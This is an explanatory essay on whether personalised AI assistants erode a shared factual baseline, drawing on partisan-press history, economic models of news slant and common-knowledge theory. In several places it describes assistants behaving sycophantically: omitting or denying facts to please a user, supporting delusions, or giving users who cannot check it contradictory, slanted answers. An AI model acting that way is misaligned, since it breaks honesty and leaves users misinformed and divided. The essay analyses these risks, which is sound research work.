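# Personalised AI assistants and shared facts: the evidence from press history and from AI studies

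## What a shared factual baseline is, and what personalised assistants might do to it

Personalised AI assistants are conversational systems whose answers depend on what they have stored or inferred about the user. Two people can ask the same assistant the same question at the same time and get different answers. How much this matters for politics depends on how the answers differ, especially whether they differ on the facts.

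In an invented case, a legislature is debating a minimum wage rise, and the official forecast is that it would eliminate 500,000 jobs and lift 800,000 people out of poverty. Two users ask the same assistant what the bill would do. One owns two restaurants and has spent months asking the assistant about payroll and suppliers. The other organises warehouse workers for a union and drafts leaflets with the assistant's help. The answers they get could differ at five levels.

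| Level | The restaurant owner's answer | The union organiser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stated | Forecast job losses: 500,000 | Forecast job losses: none |
| Facts selected | Job losses only | Fall in poverty only |
| Emphasis | Both figures, with three paragraphs on jobs and a line on poverty | Both figures, with three paragraphs on poverty and a line on jobs |
| Political stance | Both figures in equal measure, then advice to oppose the bill | Both figures in equal measure, then advice to support it |
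| Tone | Brisk, in the language of margins and rotas | Warm, in the language of members and campaigns |

If two answers state contradictory facts, at least one user has read something false. Differences in selection can do comparable harm even when every sentence is true. The owner has never seen the poverty figure, the organiser has never seen the job losses, and each is likely to think the other is lying. Differences in emphasis are milder because both readers get both figures, though someone who skims may miss a figure in the last line of a long answer. A difference in stance gives the two the same evidence but opposite advice, which is common in politics. A difference in tone need not affect the evidence at all.

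Three terms each apply to more than one of these levels. Slant means choosing, omitting or wording facts so that they favour one side, so it covers both selection and emphasis. Accommodation means moving an answer towards the user's known or inferred political view. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user even when this makes its answers less accurate. An assistant that accommodates the organiser by endorsing the bill may still report the job losses correctly, whereas a sycophantic one omits or denies them. A difference at one level is therefore not evidence of a difference at another.

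### Shared facts and common knowledge

A shared factual baseline consists of the factual claims that most people in a political community accept, whatever their politics. People who share a baseline can still disagree. The owner and the organiser, for example, share one if both accept the two forecast figures, even if they vote on opposite sides. In *Fractured Reality*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Scharfbillig, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2026) describe a "minimal common ground" on which democracy depends: that facts exist, that people can get at the truth, and that they can build consensus on shared observations. They argue that courts, elections and public health need a stable frame of reference but not perfect truth. They also grant that people have never all perceived the same reality, which makes any loss a matter of degree. A shared baseline can also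 be wrong, as it would be if nearly everyone accepted a mistaken forecast.

Common knowledge is a stronger condition than a shared baseline. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the government posts the forecast to every household, the letters can create a shared baseline, since each person who opens one learns the figures. But the figures aren't common knowledge, because nobody can be sure that the neighbours opened their letters. If an official reads the same letter aloud at a public meeting, the figures become common knowledge in the hall, because each person hears them and sees the others hearing them.

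The possibility of personalisation can weaken common knowledge, meaning what people know that others also know, even if an assistant never alters a fact. Suppose an assistant gives every user the same accurate forecast. Users still share the same facts, but each reads alone, and anyone who has heard that answers vary has some reason to doubt that the neighbours read the same figures. An organiser cannot open an argument with "as we both know". A minister who misquotes the forecast has less to fear, because listeners who notice the error do not know how many others noticed it. A front page or an evening bulletin gives people the facts and also lets them know that others are seeing the same thing.

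### How memory changes an answer

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token, given all the tokens so far: p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁). *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) defines personalisation by adding a term for the individual user, Uᵢ, so the probability becomes p(wₜ | w₁ … wₜ₋₁, Uᵢ). The same question can then have a different most likely answer for each person.

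In the simplest arrangement, Uᵢ is text added to the model's input. The software keeps information about a user between conversations, called memory, and places it ahead of the new question. In the invented case, a line such as "owns two restaurants, worried about payroll" sits above the question about the bill and makes sentences about payroll more likely. The model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training, stay the same for both users. Kirk and colleagues compare this method with more demanding ones, in which a developer retrains a model on one person's feedback or attaches a component that fetches material from that person's files. They also point to two developments that made the simpler method practical. OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, and Google DeepMind extended the amount of text a model can take in at once to 10 million tokens, enough to hold an entire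 user profile.

Assistants get information about a user in two ways. The user can write custom instructions once, such as a request for short answers or a statement of political outlook, and the software attaches them to every conversation. The assistant can also infer traits from cues. The organiser may never have mentioned a party, but the assistant could easily guess it from months of leaflets. Kirk and colleagues think that profiling is the greater danger when a system works from cues, and that explicit ratings do more to reinforce a user's existing selection of material. Inference seems worse for a shared baseline, because a user who never asked for political tailoring has no reason to take it into account.

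Even an assistant with an empty memory can adapt its answer to the person asking. Models already tend to mirror the assumptions in a prompt, as Kirk and colleagues note, so "why will this bill destroy jobs?" and "how will this bill help workers?" may produce different facts from the same assistant. The neutral point of comparison is the default answer, the one an assistant gives when it has no information about the user.

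Neutral here means only that nobody has adjusted it. Kirk and colleagues observe that developers have typically set the behaviour of systems used by hundreds of millions of people with feedback from fewer than 100 people, who followed guidelines written by a few researchers. They cite WebGPT, an early OpenAI system, which favoured Western and American customs when asked what a wedding looks like. The serious argument for personalisation is that, on questions of value, a single default can impose a minority's outlook on everyone else. The argument is much weaker for forecasts of job losses, because users' values have no bearing on what was forecast.

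### An older case of different facts for different readers

For most of the nineteenth century, the typical American newspaper was part of the partisan press, meaning that it openly served a political party. A Democrat and a Republican could read quite different accounts of the same event. American journalists later adopted the objectivity norm, the professional rule that reporters separate facts from opinions and treat the leading sides fairly. Personalised assistants closely resemble the partisan press in how they can select and emphasise facts. But a party paper declared its allegiance and printed the same edition for all its readers, and an opponent could buy a copy and answer it. An assistant can write an account for a single user that declares no allegiance and that no opponent ever sees.

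### The expectation of fragmentation

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), a book-length work led by Google DeepMind researchers, gives one of the fullest statements of the view that assistants will divide the public. Its chapter on misinformation, by Nahema Marchal and five co-authors, starts from how developers train these systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. An assistant that also has data on a user's behaviour may learn to fit its answers to that user's worldview, and so give partial or biased ones. Because most people already interpret evidence in favour of what they believe, the user becomes more entrenched and harder to correct. Across a society, the chapter argues, this feeds "epistemic fragmentation", a breakdown of shared knowledge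 in which people hold conflicting understandings of reality and do not engage with one another's beliefs.

Every step in that chain is hedged with a "may" or a "could", and the precedent Marchal and her co-authors offer is mixed. They compare assistants with a decade of recommender systems, the software that chooses what each person sees on a social media feed. Critics blame those systems for leading users towards fringe material, but the same chapter reports studies in which the algorithms shaped what people saw without measurably changing their political beliefs. Marchal and her co-authors also warn of the opposite danger, that heavy reliance on assistants could homogenise the information and ideas people meet.

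Another chapter of the work gives a reason why users' own choices would not fix the problem. It describes polarisation as a collective action problem, in which each person gains by acting for themselves but everyone ends up worse off. The restaurant owner loses nothing by getting a congenial answer, but such answers reduce the common ground that everyone shares.

Kirk and colleagues have a similar fear. A person whose assistant confirms their biases ends up with a faulty picture of the world, and when this happens to enough people, society polarises. They compare this to echo chambers on social media, where ideologically separated communities place too much trust in claims from their own side. They propose nested limits on personalisation. The law would forbid a small class of it outright, such as adapting a model to incite genocide. Companies would decide contested matters, such as whether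 a model may adopt far-left or far-right values, and users would choose the rest, including style and reading level. In the minimum-wage case, the user would choose the tone and the company would decide on political stance. The scheme does not treat factual claims separately, although a shared baseline is most vulnerable there.

The Joint Research Centre's study uses the most alarmed language and covers assistants the least. Scharfbillig and colleagues describe a move from a shared reality that disinformation occasionally disturbed to realities that each individual constructs. They mainly blame the business model of social media platforms, which sell attention and so favour provocative material. They contrast this with newspapers and television, though they trace specialised news channels back to cable television and talk radio. They cite an analysis of news on Facebook, covering about 208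 million users, that attributed roughly a third of ideological segregation to the platform's algorithm and two thirds to people's preference for engaging with congenial material. They also cite a study in which researchers re-ranked the feeds of users on X to push down anti-democratic and hostile content. Those users' dislike of the opposing party fell by about as much as it had risen over three years in the United States.

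The Facebook result suggests that a large part of the separation comes from users, and an assistant that remembers its users is unusually well placed to act on their preferences. The X result concerns feelings about opponents, which can change without any change in factual beliefs. On generative AI, Scharfbillig and colleagues worry chiefly about deception that is easy to produce and about fluent text that gives readers an illusion of knowledge, and they acknowledge limited evidence that it has changed recent elections. Their platform findings therefore bear on personalised assistants only by analogy.

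Fragmentation could also happen without assistants remembering their users. Kirk and colleagues distinguish between a model adapting to its user and a user choosing among ready-made models. If people choose assistants based on politics, and developers train each assistant on its own users' ratings, the models could diverge. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) explores that possibility with an agent-based model, a simulation of many individual users.

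### The expectation of convergence

Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, expects assistants to bring people's factual pictures closer together. He distinguishes diverging communication technologies, which polarise a population's sense of reality, from converging ones, which make the perspectives people meet more alike. Diverging technologies typically give people more varied perspectives and factual narratives than they had before. His classic example is the printing press, which spread Protestant ideas and, as the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued, let scholars compare texts and notice contradictions between them. His modern example is social media. His model of a converging technology is American network television news from the 1950s to the 1990s, when there were only three networks and each had less to gain by standing apart than a channel competing with dozens of others.

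Matthews groups language models with the networks. He cites the case of Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot and killed in her car in Minneapolis. When X users asked Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over, it answered that she had not, which annoyed many conservatives in the thread. Matthews adds that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, which he attributes to their developers training them in much the same way on very similar text. He argues that an assistant is a central system that behaves in basically the same way for everyone until a user supplies context, whereas a social media feed is tailored from the start.

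Much of the argument depends on that "until". Matthews pictures divergence as the work of a few expert users who write elaborate configuration files. Memory changes this, because the software now collects context for people who never configure anything. The Grok episode is also a favourable case for a reason he does not mention. Grok replied in a public thread, where everyone saw the same words and knew that others saw them, so the answer could become common knowledge as well as a shared fact. The owner and the organiser each get their answers in a private conversation, where neither can see what the other was told.

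Matthews has doubts, most of all about sycophancy, which in extreme cases leads an assistant to support a user's delusions. He suspects that this happens to a minority of users after very long conversations, and that the prospect of paying large damages is pushing companies to train it away, but he admits that he does not know. He also recognises that sources can converge without being accurate. Network news converged on a narrow consensus, and in 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were defying racial segregation in the American South.

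The philosopher Dan Williams builds on Matthews in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", published in March 2026 in his newsletter *Conspicuous Cognition*. He argues that social media democratised influence, while language models are a "technocratising force" that returns it to expert opinion. Roper (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* The claim depends on Williams's view of what social media did. In *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, Williams (2025) had already argued that platforms manipulated opinion less than people suppose. By removing the editors who used to decide what reached the public, they revealed popular beliefs that already existed. If so, open access to an audience caused the fragmentation, and an assistant that draws on expert sources restores something like an editor.

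In the 1920s, the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed that "intelligence bureaus" of trained investigators should assemble the facts for citizens and officials. Williams holds that commercial chatbots are now putting this idea into practice in a form Lippmann could not have imagined, according to Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet that summarised the essay.

Matthews's claim is about whether different users get the same answers, Williams's is about whose views those answers carry, and either could be right without the other. An assistant might draw only on sound expert findings and still give the owner the ones about jobs and the organiser the ones about poverty. Both would then be better informed than they would be by a partisan feed, but they would still lack a common set of facts. Matthews also says that asking an assistant to settle a dispute does not commit anyone to accepting its verdict.

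John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* makes a broader historical case, alongside a test of chatbots that drew on a large survey of American voters. In an extract on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he groups the printing press with TikTok as media that widen the pool of voices, and radio with television as media whose high barriers to entry favoured elites. Radio fits the second group badly. J. W. Brewer, a commenter on the same page, pointed out that American radio served niche audiences because its programmes were cheap to make, whereas in Britain the law long kept everyone but the BBC off the air. Scharfbillig and colleagues count talk radio among the specialised channels that came before personalised feeds.

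The same medium has supported a shared factual baseline in some cases and fragmented it in others, and the difference seems to come from the cost of entry and the number of competitors. These factors could push assistants either way. A leading model is very expensive to build, which keeps the number of suppliers small and favours convergence. But adapting a finished model to one user is cheap, and Kirk and colleagues expect that suppliers in a crowded market may compete through personalisation.

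### The expectation of little change

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint by Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan, Alexandra Siegel and Yamil Velez, argues that AI is more likely to reinforce existing patterns of exposure and behaviour than to transform how people relate to politics. It predicts that most people will go on consuming relatively little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. Its baseline for comparison is the recent past, and its argument rests on the steadiness of people's habits, whereas Matthews argues from television and the printing press.

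The argument is a useful check on the other two, which both assume that assistants will have a large effect. If the owner and the organiser hardly ever ask about legislation, tailored political answers can have little influence on them. But little change would not be entirely reassuring, because a public that already disagrees about basic facts could go on disagreeing just as much. Measuring opinions is also different from measuring factual beliefs. The owner might oppose the bill throughout, yet come to have a very different idea from the organiser of what the forecast contained.

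Nyhan and his co-authors do expect large effects in two cases. AI makes monitoring and producing content easier for actors with few resources, and governments that control its development may build their preferred narratives into it. In the second case, people would converge on claims the state has chosen, which is not the kind of convergence Matthews or Williams has in mind.

### Where the expectations part

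Much of the disagreement comes down to matters that researchers can measure.

- Does information about a user alter the facts that an assistant states or selects, or only its stance and tone? Gabriel and colleagues expect that it can distort the information itself. Matthews expects that for most people it will not.
- How much context lies behind an ordinary question? Matthews assumes very little. Each conversation that a system stores makes the assumption less safe.
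- Do rival assistants agree with one another, and will they continue to? Similar training text pulls them together, while competition for users and feedback from politically sorted audiences could pull them apart.
- Do people accept an answer that contradicts their politics, and does the change last? Convergence on facts requires that many of them do. Nyhan and his co-authors doubt that lasting shifts in opinion will be common.
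- How many people ask assistants about public affairs, and what do they give up in exchange? Even a mildly slanted assistant could narrow the gap between two people if it took the place of two partisan feeds. An accurate one could widen it if it took the place of a newspaper that both of them used to read.
- Do users know what other users read? Two answers with identical wording, one in a public thread and the other in a private chat, may inform people equally well and still differ in whether those people can rely on one another to know it.

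## What models of news markets and common knowledge predict

A newspaper prints one edition for thousands of readers, and economists have modelled in some detail how a profit-seeking publisher would slant it. An assistant can write a separate answer for each reader at almost no extra cost. The three models below give different reasons for slant and make different predictions for an audience of one. Economists designed them for newspapers and television, so applying them to assistants is an inference, except for the last model, which includes the case of full tailoring. All three concern what each person learns. The theory of common knowledge, discussed separately, concerns what people know about one another's knowledge.

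### Readers who enjoy confirmation

In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers like news that fits their beliefs and that newspapers can slant stories to suit them. Newspapers in this model slant by leaving facts out, never by inventing them. For example, if unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent, one newspaper might warn of a recession, give the new rate without the old one and quote an economist who blames the government. Another might see a turnaround, mention only the rise of 0.2 points and quote a cheerful stock market strategist.

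In the model, a paper receives data d and publishes n = d + s, where s is the slant. A reader who holds belief b gets this much satisfaction from it:

u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

Here u is the basic value of reading a paper, P is its price, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant itself, and φ measures how much the reader dislikes news that contradicts b. The reader's preferred slant is s = φ/(φ + χ) × (b − d), which moves the report part of the way from the data towards the belief. If φ and χ are equal, the report moves halfway. If φ is zero, the reader cares only about accuracy and prefers no slant.

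When every reader has a φ of zero, papers do not slant, and competition only makes them cheaper. When readers enjoy confirmation and all share one belief, a monopolist and two competitors slant by the same amount, and competition again affects only the price. When readers' beliefs differ, a single paper slants towards the average belief, so long as the extremes are not too far apart. Two competing papers instead move away from each other until each slants towards a point one and a half times as far from the centre as its most extreme reader. They do this because similar papers have to undercut each other on price. Up to that distance, moving towards the centre would win readers, but the lower price would lose more revenue than the new readers brought in.

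To see the size of these effects for the invented minimum-wage bill, suppose readers' expectations of job losses are spread evenly from 100,000 to 900,000, the official forecast is 500,000, and φ equals χ. The formulas then give each reader's resulting impression of the forecast.

| Source of news | Organiser (expects 100,000) | Reader in the middle (expects 500,000) | Owner (expects 900,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
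| One paper for everybody | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Two competing papers | 200,000 | 200,000 or 800,000 | 800,000 |
| An answer tailored to each reader | 300,000 | 500,000 | 700,000 |

The bottom row is an inference, since Mullainathan and Shleifer do not discuss a report written for one reader. But one reader is an audience with a single belief, and in their model competition does not change the slant of news for such an audience. They also note in a footnote that one owner of two papers would slant them to suit readers' tastes, but no further than the most extreme reader's taste. On this model, personalisation would leave people further apart than a single paper would, but closer together than two rival papers would. The reader in the middle would gain most, because with two rival papers that reader has no moderate paper to buy.

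However, a single paper is not always accurate. If the forecast had been 300,000, the single paper would have left everyone with an impression of 400,000, because it slants towards what readers expect on average. Readers would then share an inaccurate baseline.

The model also contains a safeguard that tailoring could remove. A "conscientious reader" who takes both papers gets all the facts, because each paper prints what the other omits. Mullainathan and Shleifer give the example of the Monica Lewinsky affair, when the left-wing press dug up whatever excused President Clinton and the right-wing press whatever incriminated him, so a reader of both could get a fairly complete picture. They conclude that diversity among readers does more for accuracy than competition does. Tailored answers keep that diversity but remove the easiest way to benefit from it, because the restaurant owner cannot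 buy the organiser's chat as a reader can buy a second newspaper.

### Readers who want the truth but cannot check it

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, show that slant can arise even when readers have no wish to see their beliefs confirmed. Readers in their model want only accurate news but cannot tell directly which outlets are good at finding it. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably doubt the newspaper's judgement. A newspaper that cares about its reputation will therefore hesitate to print the story even if it believes the story is true.

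Suppose readers are 75 per cent sure of a claim. An excellent outlet always knows whether such claims are true, while an ordinary one gets them right 80 per cent of the time. Over 100 such claims, the excellent outlet would agree with its readers 75 times. An honest ordinary outlet would agree only 65 times, because many of its mistakes contradict correct beliefs. Readers therefore take contradiction as a sign that an outlet is ordinary. If readers never learn the truth afterwards, the ordinary outlet protects its reputation by changing 10 of its 35 contrary reports to agree with readers, so that it too agrees 75 times.

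In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, an outlet slants its reports less as the chance of a later check rises, and above a certain chance it reports honestly. They point to weather forecasting, where the outcome is known within a day. When forecasters give a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 20 per cent of the time. They also found no overall favouritism towards the two New York teams in the football predictions of *New York Times* sports editors from 1994 to 2000. These examples fit the theory but do not prove it, since weather and sport differ from politics in more than the speed of checking. The model predicts more slant on foreign wars, tax policy and climate science, where the truth becomes known late or never.

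Competition reduces slant in this model, unlike in Mullainathan and Shleifer's, because a rival can expose a distorted report. With enough independent rivals, slant disappears. If one company owns all the outlets and they are equally good, they confirm one another's reports and their number does not affect slant.

The most important result for tailoring is Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding that an outlet with equal numbers of readers on each side must report honestly, because a report that raises its standing with one side lowers it with the other. An assistant may have a similarly mixed audience, but it writes each answer for one person, so this pressure disappears. If two users are each 75 per cent sure of opposite claims, neither can check, and the other numbers are as before, the assistant would give them contradictory answers on two questions in seven. By their own estimates, each user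 would lose only one or two correct answers in a hundred, so neither would have much reason to complain.

This extension is again an inference, and its limit matters for the shared factual baseline. Anyone can look up what an official forecast contains, but the effects of a bill may take years to appear, and economists may still argue about them. The model therefore implies that assistants would answer honestly about the forecast and slant their answers about the effects. A second assistant would be a much more useful check if a different company built it than if both ran on the same underlying model.

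### Readers who care about different things

Perego and Yuksel (2022), in *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, assume neither a taste for confirmation nor a concern for reputation. In their model, readers are rational and outlets have no political aims, so disagreement comes only from which parts of a policy people learn about. Their example is a health care bill that would affect the quality of care, the budget deficit and redistribution. Everybody wants better care, but people differ in how they value the other two. An outlet can cover only so much, so the more it tells readers about the deficit, the less it can tell them about quality.

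In the model, each reader picks one outlet, learns something about the bill and approves or disapproves. The chance that the bill passes equals the share who approve. A monopolist puts all its capacity into the issue of common interest, because information about it is useful to every reader. As outlets multiply, each serves a narrower group and moves capacity to that group's concerns. By the model's formulas, the common issue gets 71 per cent of capacity with two outlets and 55 per cent with four. As the number of outlets grows without limit, that share approaches 50 per cent, and the average correlation between two people's opinions of the bill approaches 0.25, compared with 0.5 under monopoly.

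Perego and Yuksel call that limit the "Daily Me", a phrase they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In it, every reader finds a source that exactly fits their needs. The model therefore includes tailoring, but by an unlimited number of outlets, whereas one assistant could do it alone. Each reader is better informed about what they care about, and pays nothing. But in any society of more than about 22 people, everyone is worse off, because the policy depends mostly on other people's approval, and those people now know more about their own concerns and less about the concern they all share. Competition also makes people less likely to pass bills that all of them would support if fully informed.

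The result depends on people having a fixed amount of attention. Perego and Yuksel found that it reverses if competition increases total learning enough, for instance if people end up fully informed. An assistant that explained a bill in a tenth of the time might increase learning that much. Even with full tailoring, half of people's attention capacity stays on the common issue, so in this model the shared baseline shrinks but does not disappear.

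*AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) adds an AI assistant to a similar model. Readers choose between ordinary outlets and a free AI source that gets the whole truth with some probability, called its reliability. With four outlets and equal weight on common and divisive issues, the paper's formulas imply that the AI changes nothing below a reliability of 37 per cent. From 37 to 61 per cent, it forces outlets to cut prices but attracts no readers. Above 61 per cent, it draws away the readers each outlet suits least. Outlets had covered common issues partly to keep those readers, so they now cover those issues less. An assistant that gives balanced answers can therefore make the rest of the news more divided.

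Liu and Zhu extend the analysis to an AI that gives each reader the ideal mix of information. They find the same mechanism with higher thresholds, 53 and 86 per cent in this example. The thresholds are higher because Liu and Zhu add random noise when the AI delivers a tailored answer, so they are not evidence that personalisation has mild effects. Tailoring itself adds nothing, because the untailored AI already reveals everything when it succeeds. In another extension, the AI's reliability depends on how much common information the outlets supply. Outlets may then cut that information to weaken the AI, even before any reader has left.

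### Common knowledge and acting together

In all these models, readers learn alone. The model in *Manufactured Ignorance* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2025) is closer to how people use news socially, because its readers value news partly for what it tells them about their neighbours' thinking. These readers start without bias, but broadcasters still lower the quality of their reports, because this fragments the audience, makes rival programmes harder to substitute for one another and so weakens price competition. As a result, readers learn less about what others think than they could have.

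The philosopher David Lewis explained in *Convention* (1969) why common knowledge matters. Drivers keep to one side of the road because each expects the others to do so, and expects them to expect the same of everyone else. Nobody works through this endless chain of expectations, but Lewis argued that a single event can support all of it if everyone has reason to believe the event happened and the event itself shows them that everyone else has that reason too. Reading the forecast aloud in the hall, as in the earlier example, is such an event.

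The mathematician Robert Aumann gave an exact definition of common knowledge in "Agreeing to Disagree" (1976). His definition starts with the actual situation and adds every situation that either of two people cannot rule out. It then adds every situation that either of them could not rule out in any of those, and so on until there is nothing left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in all of these situations. If the owner and the organiser have both read the forecast in private, the owner cannot rule out that the organiser missed it, and an organiser who missed it could not rule out that the government never published it. The collection therefore includes a situation with no forecast, so the forecast is not common knowledge, although both of them know it.

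Aumann also proved that if two people start from the same probabilities and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be the same, even if the people have seen different evidence. People who start from different assumptions can go on disagreeing openly, as probably happens in much of politics. When people share their starting assumptions, private answers remove a route to agreement, because neither person knows what the other now believes.

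Michael Chwe, a political scientist, applied the idea to ceremonies and advertising in *Rational Ritual* (2001). He argued that public rituals help people act together by letting them see that others are watching the same thing. He also found that when people buy a product partly because others do, its advertisers pay more per viewer for the most popular television programmes, since many small audiences would not have the same effect as one large one.

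A small example shows what publicity adds. Two residents are deciding whether to go to the town hall and object to a misleading claim by a minister. If both go, each gains 1. A resident who goes alone loses 2, and one who stays home gets 0. If a resident thinks the other will go with probability p, the expected gain from going is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2), or 3p − 2, so going is worthwhile only if p is at least 2/3.

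Suppose an assistant privately tells each resident that the minister's figure was wrong, and each thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the other received the same message. Someone who did not receive it stays home. Even if a resident is certain that the other would go if they had received it, the expected value of going is 3 × 0.6 − 2 = −0.2. Both stay home, although both know the truth and want to object. If the same words appear on a public notice and the two see each other reading it, each knows that the other has the message, and each gains 1 by going if they expect each other to go.

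The notice makes joint action possible but does not guarantee it. If each resident expects the other to stay home, staying home is still the better choice. The residents can also act together without perfect common knowledge. If there is a 0.9 chance that the other received the private message, going is worth 0.7 to a resident who expects the other to act on it. Field experiments have compared public and private messages to test whether publicity makes this difference in practice.

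Applying the example to personalised assistants is an inference. A company could restore some of the residents' confidence in each other by giving every user the same answer to certain questions and making that policy widely known. The confidence they need rises with the risk. If a resident who went alone lost 9 instead of 2, each would need to be 90 per cent sure that the other would go.

### Lasting publics

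Two residents who had worked together for years would need a notice less. Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make a broader argument of this kind in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They criticise research on AI and democracy for focusing on deliberation among randomly chosen citizens, who meet, reason about an issue and disperse. They argue that democracy depends on lasting publics such as parties, movements and associations, whose members pursue their interests together and expect to deal with one another again. People who lose today accept the result because they might win later.

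Farrell and Han, following the philosopher John Dewey, think a public needs feedback between the beliefs its members hold in common and the beliefs each holds individually. They describe ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition of churches, Islamic centres, child-care providers and rural organisers. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, the decision outraged the coalition's progressive Christians, while its Muslim members and Black barbershops supported the decision. The coalition held together and helped to pass a large package of social legislation the following year. Its organisers had been meeting for four hours every other Monday, and by then they knew a good deal about one another's views and limits.

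This is a single success, and Farrell and Han acknowledge that most such groups do not work like ISAIAH. They add that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis to rise. On AI, they worry that campaigns which send each group of voters its own message will assemble supporters who have no sense of common purpose and may split under pressure. They also think it possible that language models will guide people towards mainstream beliefs, and they leave it to future research to determine which effect will be stronger. Their concern about tailored campaign messages also applies to tailored answers. If the members of a union branch each asked an assistant about the bill, they could arrive at their meeting with several accounts of it and would have to agree on one before acting. A branch that meets every week could probably manage that, but people who have only the news in common could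 not.

### What the models leave out

In the three newspaper models, the supplier chooses its slant with profit in mind, but an assistant may pick one up in training without anybody choosing it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* reports an exploratory experiment in which researchers trained language models on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, each labelled with the user's party. Mistral-7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers on roughly a fifth of new survey questions, while Qwen2.5-1.5B did so on only 3 to 4 per cent. The researchers trained each model once, and the questions came from opinion surveys, so the experiment does not show that either model would change a factual figure. The results do suggest that tailoring depends on the language model as well as on the market.

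*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) models AI companies that each want to steer users towards actions the company prefers, while users want information to make good decisions. Each company can set different conversation rules for each user, who sees only the rules that apply to them. As the title indicates, personalisation helps competing companies serve their various users, but those users could still not know what their neighbours read.

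Users can also question an assistant, whereas readers cannot question a newspaper. A user who suspects an omission can ask for the strongest case on the other side, and so do the conscientious reader's work in a few seconds without buying a second source. But the user has to suspect that something is missing, and a skilfully slanted answer gives little sign of it.

The models differ on whether people who want accuracy get it. Mullainathan and Shleifer consider a public that wants only accuracy and a public in which everyone enjoys confirmation equally, but not a mixture. If their formula held for each user separately, the assistant would give unslanted answers to users who wanted them and slanted ones to users who enjoyed agreement. An owner and an organiser who both wanted accuracy would both learn that the forecast was 500,000, while two members of the same union could get different figures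 because one of them liked good news. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, all readers want accuracy but still get slanted news until they can find out who was right.

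## How partisan American newspapers were, measured from their pages

Economic models describe how publishers might slant the news, and large searchable archives of old American newspapers let researchers measure how much slant publishers printed and when it faded. Newspapers became much less partisan between the 1870s and the 1970s. How far the change had gone by 1920 depends on whether researchers measure partisanship by how newspapers described themselves or by what they printed.

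### How a party paper worked

The first national party papers grew out of a semi-official one. John Fenno started the *Gazette of the United States* in New York in 1789 to show the new federal government in a favourable light. According to Brooke's *To be 'Read by the Whole People'* (2002), Fenno hoped for a government salary but never got one, and relied instead on printing orders from two members of the cabinet, Alexander Hamilton and Thomas Jefferson. When Fenno's paper sided with Hamilton's Federalists, Jefferson installed his own clerk, Philip Freneau, as editor of a rival, the *National Gazette*. Jefferson, then Secretary of State, paid Freneau out of State Department funds (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin 2004).

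These papers attacked or defended the government but did little to organise voters. That changed after 1798, when the Federalists passed the Sedition Act, which punished "false, scandalous, and malicious" writing against the government. Nord (1991), in *Newspapers and American Nationhood*, counts 25 arrests and ten convictions, mostly of printers who supported Jefferson's party, the Republicans (a different party from today's). The law backfired, and of the 81 Republican papers in print in 1800, 44 had started since June 1798. The Philadelphia *Aurora* had previously printed whatever lists of candidates the local committees recommended, but in October 1799 it listed the opposing candidates in full and told readers to "look well to your tickets".

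Over the following decades, editors became the parties' chief spokesmen and their offices often served as local party headquarters, according to Pasley's *The Tyranny of Printers*. Thurlow Weed, for example, trained as a printer and bought a paper in Rochester to promote his candidates. He then took charge of the *Albany Evening Journal*, which he used to help elect a governor of New York in 1838 and a president in 1840. *The Rise of the Fourth Estate* (Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin, 2006) describes papers like his as bully pulpits for political bosses.

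Most editors also ran a printing business, so a party that won an election could reward friendly editors with contracts to print government laws and notices. Some editors were also made postmasters. An excerpt on the history site Bunk lists printing contracts among the spoils of victory and notes that Amos Kendall and Duff Green, two editors who had worked for Andrew Jackson's election in 1828, became his advisers. Before 1830 almost all newspapers had a financial tie to a party or a politician. An editor with such a tie could lose much of his income if his side lost, which gave him a strong reason to leave out news that might help the other side.

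In the weeks before an election, editors made their paper's allegiance clear by printing the names of their party's candidates directly under its title, issue after issue. The list also helped voters recognise a valid party ballot, since there was no official one yet. *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980* (Hirano and Snyder, 2024) quotes the historian Michael McGerr, who wrote that party members would immediately censure a paper that left the names out.

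### What readers of rival papers had in common

In 1800, few Americans could easily take both sides' newspapers, as the "conscientious reader" in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model does. Brooke found competing papers in only three Massachusetts towns, while ten others had a single paper. In New York State, only New York City and Albany had competing papers, and twenty other towns had one each. People outside the towns with competing papers had to send away for the opposing view, which only the fairly prosperous could afford.

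By 1870 readers had a much better choice, at least in cities. Figures from Gentzkow and colleagues imply that about 65 per cent of large cities with a daily paper had both a Democratic and a Republican one. By 1920 that share had fallen to about 21 per cent, because independent papers, which claimed to serve everybody, had replaced many of the partisan ones.

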